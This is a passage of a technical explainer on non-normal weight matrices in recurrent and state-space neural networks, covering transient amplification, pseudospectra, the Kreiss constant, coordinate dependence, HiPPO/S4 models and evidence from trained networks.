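Continuous time has no first step, so the symmetric-part test introduced earlier shows whether any state starts to grow immediately. Suppose a network's state r follows dr/dt = −r + Jr. Split J into its symmetric part, (J + Jᵀ)/2, and its antisymmetric part, (J − Jᵀ)/2. The antisymmetric part pushes the state at right angles to itself, so it turns the state without changing its length. The maximum relative growth rate of the length is therefore the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part, minus 1.

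If A were the matrix J, its symmetric part would have rows (0.9, 2.5) and (2.5, 0.8) and a largest eigenvalue of 3.35. An input could initially grow at a rate of up to 2.35 per unit of time.

*Spectral properties of random perturbations of non-normal Toeplitz matrices* (2025) gives two systems of the form dx/dt = Mx. One M has rows (−1, 1) and (0, −1), and the other has rows (−1, 5) and (0, −2). Both have a leading eigenvalue of −1, so eigenvalues alone cannot distinguish their long-run behavior. Because M already includes the decay term, the threshold for the largest eigenvalue of its symmetric part is 0 instead of 1. That eigenvalue is −0.5 for the first matrix, which only shrinks its inputs, and 1.05 for the second, which can enlarge an input to about 1.38 times its starting length.

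The test also explains why the random networks of Bondanelli and Ostojic are both stable and able to amplify only when the coupling strength g is between 0.71 and 1. Averaging J with its transpose halves the variance of the entries to g²/(2N). The eigenvalues of a random symmetric matrix with that variance extend to √2 g, which exceeds 1 when g is above 1/√2, or about 0.71. The eigenvalues of J itself extend only to g, so the network is stable when g is below 1. The random baseline for the Henrici departure is also about 0.71, but it is the same at every g.

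Machine-learning networks usually run in discrete time, where the threshold for amplification is different. The largest singular value of the same random matrix is about 2g, so a discrete-time linear network can amplify once g exceeds 0.5. The continuous-time test can miss this growth. For the matrix with rows (0, 1.5) and (0, 0), the symmetric part's largest eigenvalue is 0.75, below the continuous-time threshold of 1, yet one multiplication makes the input (0, 1) 50% longer.

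The test takes little compute because it needs only one eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix, which standard iterative methods find from matrix-vector products. Its main weakness is that it describes only the first instant. If J has rows (0, 6.7) and (0, 0), growth starts at the same rate as with A, but the largest amplification in continuous time is about 2.5, compared with 12.5 for A.

The initial rate also does not measure non-normality itself. Poggialini, Di Santo and colleagues (2025), in *Non-normal Dynamics on Non-reciprocal Networks*, call this rate the reactivity and study it in models of coupled excitatory and inhibitory populations. They fixed a parameter that controls the angle between two eigenvectors and varied the overall strength of the connections. Networks with the same level of non-normality could have many levels of reactivity, and strongly reactive networks made much larger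 excursions before settling.

### Pseudospectra

A change of 0.004 in one entry of A can move an eigenvalue from 0.9 to 1. Replacing the bottom-left 0 with 0.004 turns the eigenvalues, 0.9 and 0.8, into the solutions of

(z − 0.9)(z − 0.8) = 5 × 0.004 = 0.02,

which are 1 and 0.7. For a normal matrix with the same eigenvalues, reaching 1 takes a change with a norm of at least 0.1.

The best input excites the slow mode 50 times as strongly as the mode's own pattern does. This factor of 50, which numerical analysts call the condition number of the eigenvalue, is also the rate at which a very small change in the matrix can move the eigenvalue. At that rate, a change of 0.004 would move it by 0.2. The actual shift is 0.1, because 0.004 is not very small compared with the gap between the eigenvalues.

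The ε-pseudospectrum of a weight matrix W is the set of complex numbers that are eigenvalues of W + E for some matrix E with norm below ε. Equivalently, it is the set of complex numbers z for which the norm of the resolvent, (zI − W)⁻¹, exceeds 1/ε. This norm is 1 divided by the smallest singular value of zI − W. For a normal matrix, the ε-pseudospectrum consists of discs of radius ε around the eigenvalues, but for a non-normal matrix it can extend much further.

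In *Scalable Pseudospectral Analysis via Low-Rank Approximations of Dynamical Systems*, Kostić, Cvetković and Cvetković (2026) define the distance to instability as the size of the smallest change to a matrix that puts an eigenvalue on the unit circle. For a stable normal matrix, it equals 1 − ρ. For A it is 0.0040, so no change noticeably smaller than the one above could put an eigenvalue there. They point out that this sensitivity also makes eigenvalues unreliable when the matrix is estimated from data.

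Plotting a pseudospectrum means computing the smallest singular value of zI − W at each point on a grid of complex numbers. Doing this directly takes on the order of n³ operations per point. Converting W to Schur form first reduces that to about n², because triangular systems are quick to solve. Ransford draws the contours with EigTool, a Matlab toolbox. According to *Computation of Pseudospectra*, nobody seems to have computed pseudospectra numerically before 1990, apart from one plot by James Demmel in 1987.

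### The Kreiss constant

The resolvent is also related to transient growth. For |z| > 1 and a matrix with ρ(W) < 1, it is a weighted sum of all the powers:

(zI − W)⁻¹ = I/z + W/z² + W²/z³ + …

If no power has a norm above P, the norm of this sum is at most P(1/|z| + 1/|z|² + …), which equals P/(|z| − 1). A large resolvent norm outside the unit circle therefore proves that some power is large. The Kreiss constant is the strongest lower bound obtainable in this way:

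K(W) = the largest value of (|z| − 1) ‖(zI − W)⁻¹‖ over all |z| > 1.

K is the largest ratio of the distance the ε-pseudospectrum extends beyond the unit circle to ε. For A, this ratio is largest when the pseudospectrum reaches z ≈ 1.14, which is 0.141 outside the circle. A change to A of size 0.0164 can move an eigenvalue there, so K ≈ 0.141/0.0164 ≈ 8.6.

The Kreiss matrix theorem adds an upper limit. For an n-by-n matrix,

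K(W) ≤ largest ‖Wᵏ‖ over all k ≥ 0 ≤ e n K(W).

The theorem places the peak for A between 8.6 and about 47, and the true value is 13.5. Mitchell (2019), in *Computing the Kreiss Constant of a Matrix*, recounts that Kreiss's original upper bound, from 1962, had a factor of roughly c to the power nⁿ. Mathematicians took nearly thirty years and at least nine improvements to reduce it to en, which Spijker proved in 1991. The e is necessary, although Ghosh gives the factor as n alone. The 2-by-2 matrix with rows (0, 100) and (0, 0) has a Kreiss constant of about 25 and a peak of 100, which is four times as large, while a factor of n would allow at most twice.

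The gap between the two limits grows with the size of the matrix, reaching a factor of about 2,700 for 1,000 units. Over a short run, a different bound can be tighter. Writing Wᵏ as an integral of the resolvent around a circle of radius 1 + 1/k gives ‖Wᵏ‖ ≤ e(k + 1)K, which doesn't depend on the matrix size n. At step 10, this bound is about 30 times K.

The Kreiss constant is infinite whenever the spectral radius is above 1, even slightly. Mitchell gives the example of a diagonal matrix whose Kreiss constant jumps from 1 to infinity as one entry passes 1. Jarne found that trained recurrent networks can have weight matrices with eigenvalues outside the unit circle while the nonlinearity keeps activity bounded. For such matrices, one can instead divide W by its spectral radius and measure growth relative to the slowest mode, or compute the norms of the powers of W up to a chosen step.

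K is hard to find exactly because the expression to maximise can have several local peaks. Researchers used to read K off a plot. Mitchell published the first algorithms guaranteed to find the global maximum. They take on the order of n⁶ operations, or n⁴ on average in a faster version. In *Optimizing the Kreiss constant* (2019), Apkarian and Noll reformulated the continuous-time problem as finding the worst-case response of a system with one uncertain parameter between −1 and 1, which is a standard problem in control engineering.

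A rough answer takes much less computation, since every z outside the unit circle gives a valid lower bound on the peak. For the 32-by-32 matrix, Ransford reads from a plot that the resolvent norm at z = 1.01 exceeds 10⁷. Multiplying this norm by 0.01 proves that some power of the matrix has a norm above 100,000, without computing any powers.

### Matrices with the same pseudospectra but different powers

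Pseudospectra contain much more information than eigenvalues, but they do not determine the norms of all the powers of a matrix. Greenbaum and Trefethen showed this in 1993 by constructing two matrices with identical pseudospectra for every ε but different norms.

Ransford gives a simple example of how parts of a matrix can "hide behind" others. A chain of five units, each passing its value to the next unchanged, sits beside a separate chain of two units. Together they form a seven-by-seven matrix whose resolvent norm at any z is the larger of the two chains' resolvent norms. The five-unit chain has the larger norm at every z, whether the link in the two-unit chain has strength 1 or √3. The pseudospectra are therefore the same in both cases, but the operator norm is 1 in the first and 1.73 in the second.

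If two matrices have identical pseudospectra, their norms differ by at most a factor of 2, but no such bound holds for their higher powers. *On pseudospectra and power growth* (Ransford, 2007) shows that, for any factor M, there are two matrices with identical pseudospectra for which the powers of one have norms more than M times those of the other, from the second power up to a limit that depends on the matrices' size.

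Those matrices become exactly zero after a limited number of steps, so they don't show what happens at later powers. In 2013 Ransford and Raouafi constructed pairs of six-by-six matrices whose norms differ by any chosen factor at any one chosen power. Ostermann (2020), in *Pseudospectra and Simultaneous Power Control*, extended this to two chosen powers at once, using ten-by-ten matrices. *Infinite-dimensional features of matrices and pseudospectra* (2016) cites pairs whose squares have different norms even though neither matrix has repeated eigenvalues.

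This is consistent with the Kreiss theorem. Matrices with identical pseudospectra have the same Kreiss constant, so if it is finite, the peak norms of their powers can differ by at most a factor of en. The norms at a particular step can still differ without limit, because the growth may occur at different times. A pseudospectrum can therefore show that a network amplifies strongly, but predicting the size of the signal at step 7 requires the seventh power of the weight matrix.

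The known examples with large differences are artificial. The matrices in one of Ostermann's pairs differ by a factor of more than 10 at both the 7th and 13th powers, and the pair includes an entry of several hundred million. These examples show that there are things pseudospectra cannot guarantee, but they don't show how often such differences arise in trained networks. The differences cannot arise for two-by-two matrices such as A.

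Recording all n singular values of zI − W at each z, instead of only the smallest, removes most of the ambiguity. Ransford shows that if two matrices have the same singular values at every z, the norms of their corresponding powers agree within a factor of √n. For three-by-three matrices the norms agree exactly, but some pairs of four-by-four matrices that meet this condition have squares with different norms.

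### Large matrices

For matrices with thousands of rows, computing a singular value decomposition at every grid point is too slow. One established approach repeatedly applies the matrix to a starting vector and works in the much smaller space spanned by the results. With a suitable version of this method, the approximate pseudospectrum always lies inside the true one, so any growth proved from it is real. The method suits neural networks because it needs only matrix-vector products, and automatic differentiation can multiply a Jacobian by a vector without constructing the Jacobian.

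Kostić and colleagues use a different kind of structure, low rank. A d-by-d matrix W of rank r is the product of a d-by-r matrix and an r-by-d matrix. They prove that the smallest singular value of zI − W is then the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of a 2r-by-2r matrix. This reduces the computation per grid point from order d³ to order r²d, which is a factor of about 4,000 for d = 4,096 and r = 64, ignoring constants. The method also extends to a residual layer I + J_f when J_f has low rank, because adding the identity shifts the pseudospectrum by 1.

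Most matrices are at best approximately low-rank, so Kostić and colleagues also bound the error from keeping only the largest singular values. If s is the largest discarded value, the original matrix's ε-pseudospectrum lies between the truncated matrix's pseudospectra for ε − s and ε + s. If s is also smaller than the distance to instability, δ, the relative error in the Kreiss constant is at most s/(δ − s). Their method was faster by orders of magnitude in numerical tests on synthetic matrices and on models learned from simulated random processes. They did not test it on the weight matrices of trained neural networks.

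The condition on s is hardest to meet for strongly non-normal matrices, because their distance to instability can be tiny. A has singular values of 5.14 and 0.14. Discarding the smaller one removes less than 0.1% of the sum of the squared entries, but 0.14 is 35 times the distance to instability. The remaining rank-one matrix has an eigenvalue of about 1.65, so it amplifies signals without limit, while A eventually reduces every signal to zero.

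## Is non-normality a property of the network or of the coordinates?

Changing the coordinates that describe a network's state preserves the eigenvalues but can change the degree of non-normality. One objection to worrying about non-normality is therefore that, if a change of units can remove transient amplification, the amplification may not be a property of the network.

### Removing the growth

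The earlier example A has rows (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.8). If we measure the second component in units 100 times smaller, so that a value of 1 becomes 100, the same network has the matrix with rows (0.9, 0.05) and (0, 0.8). The eigenvalues are still 0.9 and 0.8, but the Henrici departure falls from 0.97 to 0.04 and the eigenvector condition number from 100 to 1.6. The operator norm falls from 5.14 to 0.91, so no input grows at any step in these units.

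The network still does what it did before. In the old units, the input (0, 1) becomes (13.5, 0.26) after six steps. In the new units, the same steps turn (0, 100) into (13.5, 26.2), so the vector's length falls from 100 to 29.5.

Another choice makes A exactly normal. If we define the squared length of the state (x, y) as (x + 50y)² + y², the sum of its squared weights on the two modes, the eigenvectors are perpendicular. The same six steps then reduce the length from 50 to 26.6. This construction makes any matrix with a full set of eigenvectors normal.

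A matrix with too few eigenvectors cannot be made normal by changing coordinates, but if it is stable, a change of coordinates can still remove its transient growth. For a stable W, choose coordinates in which the squared length of a state h is |h|² + |Wh|² + |W²h|² + …, where |·| is the original length. Applying W removes the first term, so the new length of any nonzero state falls at every step.

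In *On the stability analysis in the transition to turbulence problem*, Krechetnikov and Marsden (2008) criticized the two-variable model that Trefethen and colleagues used for turbulence. They argued that an explanation of a physical event should not depend on the coordinates. Normality does depend on them, unlike having a full set of eigenvectors, so they concluded that non-normality cannot be the fundamental cause of turbulence. They accepted that transient growth may matter while it lasts.

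### What fixes the scale

A change of coordinates also changes how inputs enter the state and how outputs are read from it. Suppose a linear network adds inputs to its state through a matrix B and reads its output through a matrix C. An input then affects the output k steps later through CWᵏB. Writing the state as h = Vz replaces W with V⁻¹WV, B with V⁻¹B and C with CV. The V's cancel, so CWᵏB is the same in all coordinates.

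If the input enters the second component of A and the output reads the first, the response is 50(0.9ᵏ − 0.8ᵏ), which peaks at 13.5 whatever coordinates are used for the state. In the rescaled coordinates the matrix no longer amplifies, but an input of size 1 now enters the state with size 100. In eigenvector coordinates the matrix is diagonal, the input map B is (50, −1) and the output map C is (1, 50). The two large modes still nearly cancel, but the factors of 50 are now in B and C.

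Changing coordinates also changes the noise. If both components of A receive independent noise of equal strength, then after rescaling the second component receives 100 times as much noise as the first. In eigenvector coordinates, the noise in the two modes has a correlation of −0.9998. The memory limits derived by Ganguli, Huh and Sompolinsky assume independent, equally strong noise in every neuron, so switching to coordinates that make the network normal does not remove them.

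The objection can be correct in a particular case, depending on the inputs the network receives. If disturbances are typically about 1 in the first component and about 0.01 in the second, the smaller unit is the natural one for the second. A typical disturbance to the second component then never raises the first by more than 0.135, so the amplification hardly matters.

Physicists also have to choose how to measure a system's state. *Nonmodal amplitude equations* (2025) notes that a flow's measured non-normality depends on whether one uses its kinetic energy or its vorticity, a measure of local rotation. *The non-modal onset of the tearing instability* (2018), a study of plasmas, recommends a norm with a clear physical meaning. It finds different amounts of transient growth in the two norms it compares, but the possible growth increases with the same plasma parameter in both. *Transient amplification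 in balanced neural networks* (2020) attributes transients to the mismatch between a network's eigenvectors and the coordinates used to observe it. On this view, amplification depends on both the matrix and how the state is measured, so the choice of measurement still has to be justified.

### Recurrent networks

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, propose a useful test. If a quantity can change when a network's parameters change but its function does not, that quantity is a property of the parameters and not of the function. For normality, the result of this test depends on the architecture.

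| Network | Coordinate changes that leave its function unchanged | Do they preserve normality? |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, tanh | Reordering units, flipping signs | Yes |
| Recurrent, ReLU | Reordering units, rescaling each by a positive factor | Not in general |
| Recurrent, linear | Any invertible change | Not in general |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm | Rotations and reflections | Yes |

In a tanh network, the nonlinearity fixes the scale of each unit. It acts on each unit separately and limits it to values between −1 and 1, so a unit measured on a different scale would need a different function. The scale also matters because growth from 0.01 to 0.135 stays in the nearly linear part of tanh, while growth from 0.5 by the same factor would saturate the unit.

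A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. Multiplying its bias, its input weights and its incoming weights from other units by 100, then dividing its outgoing weights to other units by 100, changes nothing downstream. A ReLU network with A as its recurrent matrix can therefore compute the same function as one with 0.05 in place of the 5. Interpreting a Henrici departure here requires a reason for the chosen scale, such as each unit's typical range on real inputs.

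One could reply that training produces one particular set of weights, and that their geometry is a fact about that network. Yao and colleagues accept this, but point out that we can attribute the geometry to anything more general only if we show that it is stable across training runs.

### The residual stream

A transformer's residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output, has no privileged basis. *SliceGPT* (2024) shows that rotating the whole stream and adjusting the weights to compensate leaves the model's output unchanged. This works because RMSNorm, the operation that rescales the stream before a layer reads it, divides by the vector's length, and rotation doesn't change length. More general changes of basis do change it, so *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) restricts its argument to orthogonal matrices once the model includes normalisation.

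LayerNorm, another common operation, also subtracts the mean of the entries, which singles out one direction. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to move this subtraction into neighbouring weights, so that the model uses RMSNorm instead. The architecture therefore fixes a way to measure length but no particular axes. Rotating the axes doesn't change Henrici departures, condition numbers or pseudospectra, so these measures are well defined for the residual stream.

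However, the length that RMSNorm uses may not reflect how much a disturbance affects the model's output. A long disturbance can have little effect if later layers barely use its direction, and a short one can change the next word. The stream also tends to get longer with depth. If a disturbance and the stream both double in length, the disturbance is no larger relative to the stream when the next layer normalises it.

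At the output, we can even choose how to measure length. The model scores each possible next token by a dot product between its final vector and a vector for that token. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that transforming the final vectors by any invertible matrix and the token vectors by the matching inverse leaves the output probabilities unchanged. Park and colleagues used this freedom to define a "causal inner product", in which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), this inner product is meant to give one geometry for both reading concepts from a model and steering it.

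The causal inner product is a principled choice, but not the only possible one. Yao et al. cite an objection by Golechha et al. that high-dimensional vectors are often nearly perpendicular anyway, and that the transformation itself can produce this pattern. A matrix that is normal under the causal inner product is generally not normal under the ordinary one, so anyone claiming non-normality in the residual stream should say which inner product they used.

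Yao and colleagues suggest another approach for attention's queries and keys, whose dot products determine how strongly one position attends to another. They measure the difference between two keys by how much it changes the attention scores for the queries that actually occur. The result doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. One could similarly measure a disturbance to the residual stream by its effect on the model's output probabilities.

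### HiPPO and S4

Researchers have tried to remove non-normality from state-space models, whose basic layer is a linear system, dh/dt = Wh + Bu with output y = Ch, converted into discrete steps. *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (Gu, Goel and Ré, 2021) introduced S4, which starts training with W set to the HiPPO matrix. This matrix makes the state store a polynomial approximation of the input's history. In earlier work, replacing a random W with the HiPPO matrix raised accuracy on images of digits, read one pixel at a time, from 60% to 98%.

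The three-state HiPPO matrix has rows (−1, 0, 0), (−√3, −2, 0) and (−√5, −√15, −3). Its eigenvalues are −1, −2 and −3, and larger versions continue the pattern. With 64 states, the Henrici departure is 0.99. Even so, in continuous time without input, every state shrinks from the start, because the largest eigenvalue of the matrix's symmetric part is −½.

A diagonal W would make the layer much faster to compute, but diagonalizing HiPPO is numerically unstable. Gu, Goel and Ré show that its eigenvector matrix has entries as large as about 2^(4N/3) for N states, which is roughly 10²⁵ for 64 states. These huge terms have to cancel to give an ordinary output, but standard double-precision arithmetic keeps only about 16 digits, so the rounding errors are larger than the output. *TensorSSM* (2026) relies on the condition number of this eigenvector matrix being finite. It is, but it grows exponentially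 with the number of states, so a bound that contains it may have little practical value.

S4 avoids the problem by writing HiPPO as a normal matrix minus a rank-one matrix. It diagonalizes the normal part with a unitary change of coordinates, which does not magnify rounding errors, and handles the rank-one part separately.

### Diagonal models

*On the Parameterization and Initialization of Diagonal State Space Models* (Gu, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) introduces S4D, which makes W diagonal throughout. One version drops the rank-one part of HiPPO, which changes every eigenvalue. Instead of being −1, −2, −3 and so on, the eigenvalues all have real part −½, and most have large imaginary parts. But Gu, Gupta and colleagues prove that, with the input weights halved, the state's response to a brief input approaches HiPPO's as the number of states grows. Two systems can therefore behave almost identically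 with entirely different eigenvalues.

They also tested the reverse case, a diagonal matrix with exactly HiPPO's eigenvalues. It scored 5.45 percentage points lower than their S4D-Inv version on images read pixel by pixel and 10.17 points lower on spoken words. In exact arithmetic, this model could match S4 if it had suitable input and output maps. *Provable Benefits of Complex Parameterizations for Structured State Space Models* (Ran-Milo and Lumbroso, 2024) suggests why training may not find those maps. A real diagonal model typically needs exponentially large parameters to express a given mapping, while a complex one can use moderate parameters.

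Yu, Nigmetov and colleagues (2023), in *Robustifying State-space Models for Long Sequences via Approximate Diagonalization*, found a drawback to dropping the rank-one part. For a fixed smooth input, the outputs of S4 and S4D converge as the state size grows, but at every size some input frequencies still produce very different outputs. They trained both models to estimate the amplitude of sine waves with frequencies up to 80. Above 80, S4D's estimate fell below −4 as the true amplitude rose from 0 to 1.

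Yu and colleagues instead add a small matrix to HiPPO and diagonalise the sum. For 64 states, a theorem they cite guarantees that some matrix with at most 10% of HiPPO's norm brings the eigenvector condition number below about 23,000. The resulting eigenvalues do not approximate HiPPO's, which are too sensitive to be meaningful, but the input-output behaviour stays close. The error in that behaviour is proportional to the size of the added matrix and grows only logarithmically with the number of states. On the Long Range Arena, a set of six long-sequence tasks, this model averaged 86.6% accuracy, compared with 84.9% for S4D and 86.1% for S4. It also performed well under noise at the frequencies where S4D is weak, which they chose as a worst case.

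The LRU, a recurrent layer from *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences* (2023), begins from an ordinary linear recurrence instead of HiPPO. As *RotRNN* (2024) explains, if W = PΛP⁻¹, one can replace W with the diagonal matrix Λ, the input map B with P⁻¹B and the output map C with CP. In the LRU experiments, replacing a dense matrix with a diagonal one raised accuracy from 72.2% to 86.5% on images read pixel by pixel, although both started with eigenvalues spread evenly over the unit disc. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of normality, because gradient descent also updates the two sets of parameters differently.

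If every eigenvalue indicates decay, a diagonal W therefore rules out growth in the stored state between inputs, but the response at the output can still grow. Gu, Gupta and colleagues note that the output depends on B and C only through the product of their entries for each mode. *Where Should a Gate Look?* (2026) uses this to set every entry of B to 1, provided none is zero. For A these products are 50 and −50 however the modes are scaled. Both are much larger in magnitude than the peak response of 13.5, which shows a cancellation that can't be seen from the diagonal matrix alone. If the eigenvalues were 0.9 and 0.899 with the same link of 5, the products would be 5,000 and −5,000. A diagonal model trained from scratch need not contain such cancellations, but checking for them requires examining B and C.

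### Matrices that change from step to step

The objection assumes that the network applies the same matrix at every step. Suppose instead that it alternates between A and its transpose. Both have eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.8, but their product has an eigenvalue of about 26.4, so some inputs grow by that factor every two steps. No fixed change of coordinates can remove this growth, because if one inner product made both matrices normal, two steps would multiply a state's length in that inner product by at most 0.9² = 0.81. Tanh networks can have the same problem because their Jacobians change with the state.

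For state-space models whose matrices depend on the input, *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) notes that one fixed basis can make all the matrices diagonal only if they commute. Mamba's matrices are diagonal and therefore commute, so they cannot produce this kind of growth. But requiring diagonal matrices restricts the model itself and is more than a choice of coordinates.

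If the coordinates could change at every step, eigenvalues would be arbitrary too. *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* (2026) shows that one can then turn any sequence of invertible matrices into identity matrices without changing the outputs. For example, let h(t+1) = 0.9h(t) and define z(t) = h(t)/0.9ᵗ. Then z never changes and its eigenvalue is 1, although h shrinks by 10% at every step. To keep the outputs the same, the readout must multiply z by 0.9ᵗ.

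## Are trained recurrent networks non-normal, and do they use it?

Most trained recurrent networks that researchers have checked are non-normal. This is expected, because normal matrices are so rare that almost any training update makes a normal matrix at least slightly non-normal. Two more informative questions are whether training adds more non-normality than chance would, and whether the network's performance depends on it.

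### Why training might favour non-normality

The main theoretical reason to expect recurrent networks to be non-normal is memory under noise, since normal networks have a total capacity of only 1 and feedforward chains can approach N, the number of neurons. *Memory traces in dynamical systems* also finds that, to reach N, a network's hidden chain must amplify the input faster than linearly for a number of steps of order N, and the input must enter in the pattern that suits the chain. If neurons saturate, capacity cannot exceed √N, which is 10 for a network of 100 neurons. A network can reach this limit by spreading the growing signal over more neurons at each stage, so that none saturates.

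Machine-learning researchers often start training from an orthogonal matrix because it preserves the length of every vector, which keeps signals and gradients from exploding or vanishing. Orhan and Pitkow (2019), in *Improved memory in recurrent neural networks with sequential non-normal dynamics*, argued that preserving length is the wrong goal once a network has noise or a nonlinearity. They fed random numbers into untrained networks of 100 units, one per step, and tried to recover the first number from the state at step 100 with a linear readout. Without noise or nonlinearity, an orthogonal network and a chain both allowed perfect recovery. With either one added, the chain did better. In a chain each input occupies its own unit, so the nonlinearity distorts it but doesn't mix it with other inputs. The test suited the chain, which was just long enough to hold the first input until step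 100.

A more recent analysis suggests that ordinary training may favour normal matrices instead. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, studied a linear network that receives a brief input of size z and must output z after a delay τ. When they penalised large weights, the best recurrent matrix for long delays was symmetric, and therefore normal. Its single active pattern, with an eigenvalue just below 1, received the input, sustained itself and drove the output. Gradient descent from small initial weights led to a similar solution.

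When they penalised activity instead, the best networks were strongly non-normal and resembled chains with some feedback. These networks kept activity low during the delay and amplified the signal just before the readout. A purely feedforward chain of N units can reduce total activity roughly in proportion to 1/N.

This saving makes the output more sensitive to noise. Let x(t) be the network's response to an input of size 1, and let q(t) measure how much a small disturbance at time t would change the output at time τ. The dot product of x(t) and q(t) is 1 throughout the delay, because the output has to equal the input. The product of their lengths is therefore at least 1 at every moment, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

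(total squared length of x) × (total squared length of q) ≥ τ².

For a network at this limit, halving the activity cost doubles the variance that noise adds to the output.

This and the result that amplifying chains remember best under noise can both hold, because the two analyses fix different quantities. In the memory-capacity calculation, the input enters at full strength, and amplification makes it larger than the noise that arrives later. Qian and Pehlevan fix the size of the output, so a network can reduce its activity by taking in a weak copy of the input and amplifying it to full size, which also amplifies the noise. Whether non-normality helps memory therefore depends on how strongly the input enters and on what the network has to minimise.

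They found similar trade-offs when they trained tanh networks to remember one of two inputs. With a high penalty on weights, the networks stored each input as a stable state. Below a critical penalty, those stable states disappeared and the networks used transient sequences of activity instead.

### Starting from a chain

Orhan and Pitkow also trained networks from four kinds of starting matrix. Two were normal (a scaled identity matrix and a random orthogonal matrix), and two were non-normal (a chain and a chain with weak feedback). The tasks were to copy ten symbols from the start of a 500-step sequence, add two marked numbers in a sequence of 750, and classify images of digits from their pixels in scrambled order. For each task, they did 462 runs from each non-normal start and 594 from each normal one, using many different settings.

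The chains generally reached lower losses. On the copy task, 46 runs from the plain chain and 11 from the chain with feedback got below half the loss of random guessing, but no run from either normal start did. Gains on language modelling were much smaller. On Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, the chain with feedback had a character-level loss of 1.307, and both normal starts had 1.312. An LSTM, a recurrent network whose learned gates control what it stores and forgets, reached 1.175.

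These results show that a chain can be a good starting point for training, but not that training creates chains, so Orhan and Pitkow also examined networks that began with normal matrices. Every successfully trained one had become non-normal. They measured this with the unnormalised Henrici index, which is the size of the feedforward part itself. For networks that started with orthogonal matrices, the index averaged 2.74 on the addition task (100 units) and 2.72 on the digit task (25 units).

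If the eigenvalues stayed near magnitude 1, these values correspond to normalised Henrici departures of about 0.26 and 0.48, both below the 0.71 of a random Gaussian matrix. The addition networks also used ReLU units, so their departures depend on how each unit is scaled.

The pattern of connections is better evidence that training builds chains. Orhan and Pitkow sent a single pulse into each trained network and ordered the units by when their activity peaked. On average, connections from earlier-peaking units to later-peaking ones were stronger than the reverse connections, and the strongest went to units a short distance ahead in the order. Sorting units by peak time could produce some of this asymmetry by itself, but the asymmetry was absent in the untrained identity networks and much weaker in the untrained orthogonal ones.

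The benefit did not carry over directly to LSTMs. Initializing all of an LSTM's recurrent matrices as chains gave nearly identical losses to initializing them as orthogonal matrices. After training, the matrix that computes new content for the memory showed a chain-like pattern, but the matrices for the three gates did not. Initializing only the new-content matrix as a chain, and the gate matrices with a different pattern, gave small gains on two of three language tasks.

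### Learning the feedforward part separately

*Non-normal Recurrent Neural Network (nnRNN)* (Kerg, Goyette and colleagues, 2019) introduces a network that learns how non-normal its recurrent matrix should be. The network stores this matrix in Schur form, so it can learn the eigenvalues and the feedforward part T separately. A penalty keeps the eigenvalues' magnitudes close to 1, while only mild weight decay constrains T. Setting T to zero and every eigenvalue's magnitude to 1 gives an orthogonal network.

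With eigenvalues of size 1, T can make signals and gradients grow, but only polynomially. For example, the k-th power of the matrix with rows (1, x) and (0, 1) has kx in its top-right corner. An eigenvalue of size greater than 1 would cause exponential growth.

On a copy task with a delay of 200 steps, the network's weight matrix started orthogonal and stayed nearly so, because T remained almost zero. The network learned as quickly as networks restricted to orthogonal matrices. When the network was trained to predict the next character in Penn Treebank, T developed a lot of structure, including a chain, and the average eigenvalue magnitude fell to about 0.958. A mode with an eigenvalue of that magnitude shrinks by a factor of e in about 23 steps.

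The non-normal network also predicted text slightly better than expRNN, the best orthogonal network in the comparison. The table gives the test loss of both in bits per character, where lower is better.

| Comparison | Steps of backpropagation | Non-normal | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of parameters | 150 | 1.47 | 1.49 |
| Same number of parameters | 300 | 1.49 | 1.52 |
| Same number of units | 150 | 1.47 | 1.51 |
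| Same number of units | 300 | 1.49 | 1.55 |

The comparison with equal parameters is fairer, because with equal units T gives the non-normal network about half a million extra weights. An LSTM with the same number of units did better than either, at 1.37.

Every normal initialization failed the copy task for Orhan and Pitkow, but orthogonal networks solved it quickly for Kerg and colleagues. The experiments differed in both sequence length and nonlinearity. Orhan and Pitkow used a nonlinearity that distorts negative values from the start of training. Kerg and colleagues used one that initially leaves the state unchanged, and they describe this choice as critical because a nonlinearity makes copying very hard. An orthogonal matrix may therefore be ideal for copying in a nearly linear network but a poor initialization in a more nonlinear one.

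### One task, many eigenvalue distributions

Jarne's networks show that a task can constrain a trained matrix's eigenvalues only loosely. Jarne trained networks on AND, OR, XOR and a flip-flop, a one-bit memory that one input sets and another resets, with more than 20 networks for each task and each kind of starting matrix. In over 70% of the AND and XOR networks, at least three eigenvalues ended up outside the unit circle, usually one real eigenvalue and a complex pair. In about 10%, all the eigenvalues outside the circle were real. Even on the same task, some networks represented an output of zero by settling into a steady state and others by oscillating.

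All of these networks were at least slightly non-normal, but much of the non-normality came from the starting matrix. Training changed the standard deviation of the weights by less than 0.5% and moved only a few eigenvalues out of the circle, so the Henrici departure must have stayed fairly close to its starting value.

Jarne also found that the symmetric part of every trained matrix had an eigenvalue above 1, which is the condition for amplification in continuous time. This is weak evidence of non-normal amplification in these networks, because the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part is always at least as large as the largest real part of any eigenvalue of the full matrix. Any network with an eigenvalue whose real part exceeds 1 therefore meets the condition, even if its matrix is normal, and Jarne found that the OR task requires such an eigenvalue.

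### The Continuous Thought Machine

The most detailed measurements come from a much larger network, the Continuous Thought Machine, which Darlow and colleagues introduced in 2025. It is a recurrent network that works on a fixed input for a set number of internal steps, called ticks. The version trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has 4,096 neurons and runs for 50 ticks. At each tick, it attends to selected parts of the image, updates its neurons and adds to a memory of which pairs of neurons have been active together. It computes its answer from that memory.

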